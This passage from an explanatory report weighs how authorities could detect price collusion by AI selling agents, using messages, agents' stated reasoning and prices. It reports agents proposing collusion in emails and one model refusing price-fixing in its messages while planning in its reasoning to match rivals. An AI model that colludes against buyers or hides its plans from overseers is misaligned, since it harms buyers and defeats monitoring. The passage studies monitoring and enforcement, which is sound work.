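| Prices | Harm to buyers, with or without messages | Modest overcharges, agreements that fail | High costs, habit, instructions to protect margins |

Messages provide the strongest legal evidence, but interpreting them takes judgment. In Andres and colleagues' experiment, the participants playing the authority had training and a financial incentive, yet they agreed with the lawyer about whether a seller had joined a cartel only 76% of the time. AI judges can read far more messages, but most messages are innocent, so even a low error rate produces many false alarms. About 2.6% of the vending agents' emails involved collusion. If a monitor caught 57% of these and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the rest, it would flag about 15 emails that involved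 collusion and 23 that didn't for every 1,000 sent. Li and colleagues' small hand-labeled sample implies these error rates for misaligned emails in general.

Agents can propose collusion without profiting from it, as the Qwen traders did, so a message correctly flagged as collusive may not mean that buyers paid more. An authority might still want to punish these proposals, since a more capable agent could succeed with the same proposal, but it shouldn't estimate the harm by counting them.

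An agent's stated reasoning can reveal plans that its messages leave out. For example, an overseer who saw only Claude Fable 5's refusal to fix prices wouldn't have known that it planned to match its rivals. But reasoning can also raise false alarms, as it would have with Agrawal and colleagues' silent sellers.

The mitigation study gives a similar reason for caution. It reports that sentences about price wars fell from 1,610 without an intervention to 503 with the warning and 670 with the penalty. But the first figure appears to cover 42 runs and the other two only 14 each, which would be about 38, 36 and 48 sentences per run. If so, prices fell without any clear drop in this kind of reasoning, and an overseer who counted such sentences would have missed the improvement.

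Of the three, only prices measure harm directly, and an authority can often see them without the firms' cooperation. But high prices are common without any agreement. When Hinloopen and Soetevent's groups could not talk, the market price was above the competitive level 47% of the time. Forced price cuts, as in Tran and Yu's audit, can help distinguish enforcement from habit, but an authority would need access to the agents to run them.

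An authority could combine these methods by using prices to choose which markets to investigate and then reading messages to look for an agreement. That would reduce the number of innocent messages it has to examine, though it would miss agreements that haven't yet raised prices. Firms would have to keep complete logs, including the instructions they gave their agents. If the logs contain no agreement, a cartel case will be hard to bring even if the agents are punishing each other's price cuts. The authority would then need powers that don't depend on proving an agreement, such as the CMA's market investigation powers.
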